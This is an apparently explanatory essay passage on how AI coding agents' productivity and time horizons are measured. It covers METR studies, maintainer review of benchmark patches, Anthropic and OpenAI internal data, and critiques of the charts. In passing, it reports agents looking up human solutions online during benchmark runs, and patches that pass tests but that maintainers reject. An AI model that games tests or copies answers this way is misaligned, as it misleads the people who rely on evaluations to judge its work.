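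### Estimating the hours from transcripts

A cheaper approach is to look at what developers did with AI and estimate how long they would have needed without it. A week before the update, METR (2026) published a trial of this method on 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced the transcripts in January.

A METR researcher measured the time people spent working with AI by dividing each person's day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. Several sessions in the same window counted only once. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero.

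Dividing the estimated time by the measured time gave factors between about 1.5 and 13 for the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others mostly used one at a time. This suggests that METR's trials, in which developers worked on one issue at a time, might miss some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

The researcher treats the calculated factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR staff, but usually too high. Staff also specialize, so they would have done many of the tasks faster than a generic engineer. Several of them estimated their own speed-up for a few days' work, and every answer was below the calculated figure.

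The transcripts also include work that nobody would have done without AI. In one sample of eight pieces of finished work, the staff member would have skipped three and a half, which made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If someone spends an hour with an agent on a tool that would have taken ten hours to write by hand, but was worth no more than an hour of work, an estimate based on the transcript gives nine hours saved when the real saving is zero.

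Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By language models' estimates, 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes that would have taken an experienced engineer over 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are roughly right, these engineers produced more code on those days than they could have written by hand. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

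An accurate speedup for AI-assisted tasks does not apply to a whole job. METR's researcher gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. That person does in eight hours what would once have taken 20, a gain of 2.5 times, but only if the extra code needs no extra meetings. If every four hours' worth of handwritten code requires four hours of meetings, AI shortens an old eight-hour day to five hours, a gain of only 1.6 times.

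### Code, reviews and releases

Field studies measure what developers produce instead of guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on which AI tools they used. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not, then compared how many commits (saved sets of code changes) each group made. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

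The gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product. Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, increased by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September article about the study. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

Their explanation is that people still have to do some steps, which hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. Elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that adding more of one helps little without more of the other. In a hypothetical case where the two start with equal weight in the standard economic formula for such production, increasing AI effort to 2.8 times its original level while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited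 AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%.

Reviewing is one of these human steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company under an "enterprise 2x mandate". Developers there came to use AI to produce about 90% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they go into the shared code. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

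The company kept up without reviewing pull requests faster. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were just as likely to be accepted.

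Neither study measures hours saved. Developers who opened three times as many pull requests may have finished three times as much work, but they may also have made changes they would once have left undone. AI-written pull requests were larger, so the company's increase doesn't come simply from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. If fewer people review each change, though, some of the time saved on reviews may later go to repairs.

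### Twelve times as productive, and twice as fast

Developers' own estimates are higher than almost anything researchers have measured. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, published in May (METR, 2026), the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which developers had misjudged their own speed.

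Anthropic's staff have given higher estimates of their productivity gains with each new model. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their median estimate in February was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The Decoder reported that in March the median among 130 employees was four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd doubts that the gains are this large and cites an estimate of about 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its small sample, the framing of its questions and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers.

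Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, which let METR compare employees' estimates of their own productivity with other evidence. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But METR found, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that the company's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

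Both figures can be true because 12 refers to how much more work individuals believe they get done, while 1.9 refers to how quickly the company's models improve. An engineer might write an analysis tool in an hour instead of a day and a half, then wait as long as before for a training run to finish. If AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take half their time, and no faster at the rest, they complete all their work 1.85 times as fast.

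METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next year, though it was not confident about this. Even if progress continues, slow steps can keep the overall gain far below a factor of 12.

The two figures also cover different periods. The 1.9 figure covers a whole year, and for much of it the staff had weaker models and reported much smaller gains. The staff gave their answer in October about the best model they had by then. Anthropic finished training its newest internal models only between July and October, and work the staff did faster in October could hardly affect models that were already trained.

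The figure of 12 is probably also too high. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and people had given them little thought. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error here would reduce 12 to 8, which would close only part of the gap with 1.9. But the error could easily be larger in a quick poll about work that people would never have attempted without AI.

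In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding and every result requires a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the number of results and the amount of useful code. The eightfold increase therefore means that either the added code is worth less or researchers now use code in place of other work, for example by testing ideas they would once have ruled out by thinking.

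Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than double researchers' total output in every economic model he tried. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree and that only Claude checked the mathematics. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, which undermines the assumption.

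The measured figure of 1.9 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's current pace were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the faster progress may also be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade.

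The faster progress may also have causes other than AI use. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that using AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it called that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers speed up.

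## Code that passes the tests and code that would be accepted

How much time an agent saves a developer depends on how much work its code still needs. Most coding benchmarks don't measure this, because their scorers usually just run tests. Maintainers look at much more than whether a patch passes tests before they merge it into the project's shared code.

### What the tests leave out

A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. One issue in stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library, is a request for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting emoji and other composite characters. One of the function's tests runs it on the word "hello" with the positions 0 and 3 and checks that it returns "hel".

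In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the tests come from the developers who originally solved the issue. The agent never sees the tests, so it can't write code that just returns the expected answers. Testers can reuse the tests on every new model without paying anyone to read the code.

Maintainers have to understand and change code for years after they accept it, so most projects want documentation, consistent formatting and new tests that will catch later mistakes, as well as working code. A patch should also use functions the project already has and leave unrelated code alone. Tests of a function's output detect few failures to meet these requirements.

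METR tested an agent on the stdlib-js issue, and it wrote a function that worked as well as the one a human wrote. But the agent's function checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use an existing function that already counted characters correctly. The patch also had formatting errors, poor documentation and too few tests. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the patch.

### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

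That patch comes from a study METR published on 12 August 2025. METR took 18 issues from two projects in its productivity trial, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, in a basic harness.

The agent's code passed all the hidden tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR left out runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. METR then manually reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues. Four of these patches passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

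| Defect | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Errors in formatting or type declarations | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

Every patch had at least three of the five defects. Apart from faults in the core function, the defects were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. But only four patches passed, so the percentages for passing patches are very rough.

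METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's patches mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four patches that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the others. The maintainers had taken 78 minutes per issue on average, so starting from the agent's patch would save them about 36 minutes, but instructing the agent and reading its code could easily use up most of that. METR thinks the defects in patches like these help explain why AI slowed developers down in its trial, even though the model's time horizon was about an hour.

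METR's reviewers roughly guessed the repair times by comparing each patch with the human solution. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so an agent might do better in a small project whose owner doesn't care much about documentation.

### What the maintainers accepted

On 10 March 2026, METR published a larger study with four project maintainers as reviewers. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a testing tool. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for those issues in runs by Epoch AI.

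The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They could not run their projects' automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, since nearly every patch in the earlier study was missing tests.

In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it asked the maintainers to review patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues. They would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues.

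Reviewers also disagree with each other and change their standards. METR therefore had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, though they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR uses this 68% as a baseline and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 56 of 100 issues and the maintainers accept 21 of them. The unadjusted gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives 31%, while the test score stays at 56% because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjusted gap is 25 points. METR's average gap across the five models is similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

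The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't account for this uncertainty. In the example, the adjusted gap could be from 18 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches from their own projects and judged them more leniently, which would make the baseline too high and exaggerate the gap. But neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole gap.

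The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Some patches were rejected for style, but according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many had basic functional errors and did not solve the problem even though they passed the tests.

A higher test score also did not always mean more acceptable patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches the maintainers accepted barely changed. They often rejected the extra patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models.

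### One attempt without feedback

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt per issue and received no feedback, whereas people usually revise their patches after a review. METR expects that better prompts and harnesses could solve many of the remaining problems, such as ignoring a project's conventions. For example, a reminder may be enough for an agent that forgets the documentation.

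Acceptance rates are much higher when a developer works with the agent. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 pull requests that agents opened between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 80% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). In most cases, a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and merged it. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. The 80% therefore reflects the developers' work as well as the agents', whereas METR's figures are for agents working alone.

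Merge decisions in real projects are also an imperfect measure of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review, and another that only 35.7% of rejections reflect a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers may reject good code because they no longer want the feature, or merge bad code without reading it.

Careful code review can miss faults that a measurement would reveal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. Eighteen improved performance as intended, but nine made no significant difference or made it worse. Of the 28 fixes that included tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not show that the fix worked. For performance fixes, a good automatic scorer would be stricter than these maintainers were.

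### Scoring newer models

The newest model in METR's March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. More recent results come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The projects' maintainers wrote the criteria for an acceptable patch and marked some as blockers. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

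Some of the criteria automate checks that reviewers usually make. Cognition runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. It also limits which files a patch may change and has a language model judge whether the code is readable.

In one task, the agent has to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker.

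In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on the hardest 100, at 54.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The two results come from different versions of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online. The increase still suggests that newer agents are better at meeting maintainers' requirements, although they miss many of them on hard tasks.

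Cognition's results are weaker evidence than a review by maintainers. The maintainers wrote the criteria, but tests and a language model apply them, so an agent can still satisfy the scorer with a patch that a person would reject. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. If language models can grade code quality reliably, AI companies can also use them to train agents, and METR suggested in 2025 that the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code might then be temporary.

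Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which an estimated 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. These figures depend partly on which tools people use and whether they check the code before submitting it, so they don't measure what the best agents can do.

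### One agent, two time horizons

In its March study, METR also calculated two time horizons for each model, one from the test results and one from the maintainers' decisions. It used the estimated human times from SWE-bench Verified for both.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, 95 issues | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
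| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both time horizons in each row come from the same patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about six times as long when based on the tests as when based on the maintainers' decisions. The ranking also changes, as GPT-5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the tests but behind it on the maintainers' decisions.

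The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR also appears to have used the maintainers' raw decisions without adjusting for the 68% baseline. With that adjustment, a 50% success rate corresponds to a raw acceptance rate of 34%. If the curve had the same slope as the invented agent's in earlier sections (β = 0.6) and the baseline were the same for tasks of every length, the adjusted time horizon would be about 2.1 times as long as the raw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon would then be about 17 minutes instead of 8, or about a third of the 50 minutes calculated from test results.

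It is much less clear whether acceptance is also improving more slowly than test scores. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The difference was only weakly statistically significant and largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The time horizons were too noisy to show a difference in doubling time.

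METR's main chart also relies on automatic scoring, and METR warns that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole. But dividing the published time horizons by six would be wrong, because most of METR's timed tasks are self-contained and often have no project conventions for the solution to follow.

Stricter scoring would also increase the human times, because developers would need longer to produce code that a maintainer would accept. Suppose a developer fixes a bug in four hours, then needs another hour to write tests and documentation. Under the stricter standard, the task's human time is five hours, and only patches that meet the same standard count towards the agent's success rate.

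## Whether results on timed tasks carry over to other work

People who cite a time horizon usually want to know about work outside the test. Their reasoning, which they rarely spell out, goes roughly like this:

1. An agent completes half of the tasks in METR's suite that take people four hours.
2. Real tasks that take people four hours are like the ones in the suite.
3. The agent can therefore complete half of the real tasks that take people four hours.

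Most of the dispute is about whether real tasks are like those in the suite. Results carry over as long as agents succeed as often, on average, on real tasks as on suite tasks of the same length, even if the tasks look different. For example, a bug in a payroll system can represent a bug in a game if agents fix both equally often.

If agents succeed less often on real tasks than on timed ones, it matters whether the ratio between their time horizons on the two stays constant. A constant ratio, like a constant percentage error in the human times, only delays the trend. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months and the horizon for real work is always a tenth as long, real work is a little over 13 months behind. But if the horizon for real work doubles only every eight months, the ratio also doubles every eight months, and METR's chart becomes a worse guide to real work each year.

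### How messy the tasks are

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin begins his critique with this list. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require them to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. In real work, a developer who deletes the wrong table from a live database can't start again from a clean copy, and customers keep placing orders in the meantime.

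To measure the effect of such differences, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in their suite for "messiness". A task gets one point for each of 16 properties it has, such as mistakes being irreversible, the environment changing by itself, or the agent having to search for information it needs. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

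Among tasks that took humans the same amount of time, each additional point in a task's score lowered the agents' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Their success rate would therefore be about 32 percentage points lower on a four-hour task with a score of 6 than on one with a score of 2.

Kwa and colleagues compared agents' progress on messier and less messy tasks. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that messiness delays when agents reach a given success rate but has little effect on how fast they improve.

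However, the evidence covers only the lower half of the scale. A research paper with a score of 12 would be almost 9 points above the suite's average. If each point lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, the total drop would be about 70 percentage points, but many agents already succeed less than 70% of the time on tasks of several hours. The relationship therefore can't stay linear that far, and the suite has no tasks that would show how it changes at higher scores.

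### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) makes a wider comparison across nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores instead of new tests. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to fit both the slope and the time horizon of the success curve. For these, METR assumed a slope β of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and then found the time horizon that would produce the published score.

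Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take an hour. An agent that solves 50% of them has a time horizon of about 24 minutes, whatever the slope β. If it solves 80%, the horizon is about 150 minutes with β at 0.6, but only 81 minutes if β is really 1.2. Both exceed the longest task in the benchmark. METR warns that many of its estimates also go beyond the available task lengths, and that readers should treat the result for any single benchmark as noisy.

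| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving, Tesla | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

METR's suite was in the middle of the first group, so its trend was not specific to the tasks METR had chosen. Computer use was far behind but improving at about the same rate. A time horizon of 2 minutes has to double about 5.6 times to reach 100 minutes. At four months per doubling, that takes just under two years, which matches METR's estimate of the delay.

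Agents' lag on computer-use tasks probably has little to do with reasoning. The developers of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking might lengthen the time horizon quickly, though METR notes that inaccurate clicks may not explain the poor results on WebArena, the other benchmark. Physical work can be even further behind. In January, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

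The method fails for videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip through a long video, so its length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about it. Questions about longer videos also don't necessarily take more steps to answer. METR tested another model on a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, and the length of those parts also had little or no effect on the model's success rate.

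METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had only examined areas that already had benchmarks. Benchmark developers choose these areas partly because they expect progress there. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. If other benchmark developers do the same, rapid improvement in the following years is partly a result of which tasks they chose. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that hardly appear in these benchmarks.

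AI agents may also improve faster on benchmarks than on other work because of how they are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. This is easiest when a program can run and score the tasks cheaply, and tasks like that also make good benchmark tasks. AI companies can therefore train models directly on the kind of work that benchmarks measure, even if the benchmark's own tasks never appear in the training data.

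### Computer work that takes more than an hour

In June 2026, the developers of OSWorld published a much harder successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). The original tasks take a person about two minutes each, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of that benchmark. The 108 new tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old web portal by following a PDF tutorial. It has to find the right amount in messy receipts and an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email then changes the task, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

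Opus 4.8 again had the highest score, but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks within the limit of 500 steps per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 13%. The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points, so it often did much of a task without finishing it.

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's software tasks. If every task took the median 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, a success rate of 20.6% would correspond to a time horizon of about 20 minutes. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own suite, about 36 times as long. The calculation does not account for variation in task length, but the ratio is close to the one METR found for computer use a year earlier.

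Human time also predicts difficulty less well here. Agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, but they also often failed at tasks that people found easy. They had little trouble with basic clicking or coding, but they forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. Less than 7% of their effort went into finding and repairing their own mistakes. Reading a new email adds only a few seconds to a person's time on a task, but an agent that never checks the inbox fails the task.

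*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that progress on time horizons carries over only partly to this kind of work. The result is better evidence of agents' current ability than of how fast that ability is growing, because a new benchmark has no earlier scores for comparison.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI examined tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help doubled from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

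These percentages look like METR's, but they come from whatever work OpenAI's staff delegated to its agents, not from a fixed set of tasks with timed human baselines and scorers. The tasks change from month to month, and OpenAI estimates both how long each would have taken a human and how many the agents completed on their own. Outsiders can't rerun these internal tasks, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

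An agent's success rate depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, up to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. If agents complete 40 of 100 tasks but need help with 22 of those, their success rate is 40% with help and 18% without it. Only the lower figure is comparable with METR's results, because METR's agents have to finish alone.

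The rates also varied widely by type of research work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
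| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Success rates also vary across broader categories. TechRadar reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Task length may explain some of the variation, since checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than writing software to serve a model. But even within one company's technical work, agents succeed three times as often at some kinds of task as at others. An average time horizon would be little help to a researcher deciding whether to delegate a particular job.

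Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Naam's case against the charts

In November 2026, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such records show that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He calculated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He found an even larger error, of more than a hundredfold, in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

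Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing.

Naam accepts that the charts may be right about the benchmark, but he objects to treating benchmark tasks as typical of real work. OpenAI's own November report supports this objection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

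The size of the gap is less certain. Naam compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with an estimate rather than a time horizon that METR measured for the same models. He uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest measured 80% horizon he mentions is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the 33-fold gap depends on extending the rule to newer models. Those models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so the real gap may well be larger than 15-fold, but nobody has measured it.

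Part of the gap may arise because the estimates time different people. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small experiment. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a 16-minute task would take an outsider between 80 minutes and almost 5 hours. Naam acknowledges this difference but estimates it at no more than tenfold, which is too small to explain the whole gap.

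The standard for success probably differs too. In METR's maintainer study, one model's time horizon was six times as long when success meant passing tests as when it meant maintainers accepting the code. A researcher who needs a working experiment may be similarly strict. If familiarity with the code and stricter standards each made a sixfold difference, together they would produce a 36-fold gap, but neither factor is known for OpenAI's tasks. A gap caused by stricter standards would still matter, since a researcher can't use a result that merely passes a test.

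Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon by a larger proportion than a 50% horizon. If ambiguous instructions or broken tools make one task in ten impossible, the invented agent's 50% horizon falls from 128 minutes to 99, and its 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to 12. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks, so his 16 minutes already include a correction, though its proper size is uncertain.

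Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect. If OpenAI mistakes a six-hour job for a half-hour one and the agent fails it, the failure is recorded as one on a short task. Enough such errors make the success curve shallower and shorten the 80% horizon, even if the estimates are right on average.

### Whether the gap is growing

Researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve. The overall success rate can then fall even though the agents have become better at every kind of task. In an invented example, agents in spring succeed at 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of difficult ones. Researchers delegate equal numbers of both, so the overall success rate is 40%. By autumn, the rates have risen to 75% and 30%, but four fifths of the delegated tasks are now difficult, so the overall rate is 39%.

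Success rates can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers may learn what agents are good at and stop giving them jobs they can't do. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase since March. A fixed suite avoids this problem because every agent attempts the same tasks.

The growth rate also depends on the required success rate. OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough calculation, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups and a curve of METR's form through each month's two points:

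| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than the four months many people now quote for METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grows. Both rows come from the same percentages. They differ because October's curve is shallower, which happened because the agents' odds of success improved more on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one.

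This calculation extends the curves well below two hours, so the 80% values in particular are very rough. They may be close to Naam's corrected figure only by coincidence. Still, the calculation shows why slow growth at 80% is weak evidence that progress on real work has slowed in general. Agents may still fail unpredictably at easy jobs while getting much better at hard ones. A fixed share of impossible or wrongly timed tasks would also hold back the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

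Naam's data are therefore a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of work inside an AI company, but they don't show whether the gap between METR's tasks and real work is growing or holding steady. A company could find out by keeping a random sample of old assignments, giving the same ones to each new model, and having the same people judge the results. Changes in task selection would then not affect the comparison, though the sample would gradually become less typical of what the company's researchers do.

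### Work that needs judgment

All the comparisons so far involve tasks where it is fairly clear whether the agent succeeded. In their November 2026 update, which also contains the new TH2 time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues at METR looked at AI research work that depends more on judgment. *MIT Technology Review* reported on two of the tasks, and Newsroom America summarised its article.

For one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, though newer models did somewhat better. METR described the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they may be stricter than most readers of such a proposal. But experts like them would have to rely on the designs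 if AI took over this work.

In the other task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This suggests that the models have trouble telling good work from bad, as well as producing ideas. This matters for automating research, because an agent that works alone has to decide which of its own results are worth pursuing. Philosophy is a hard test case, though, because experts often disagree about how good an argument is, so the outcome depends on whose scores METR treats as the standard.

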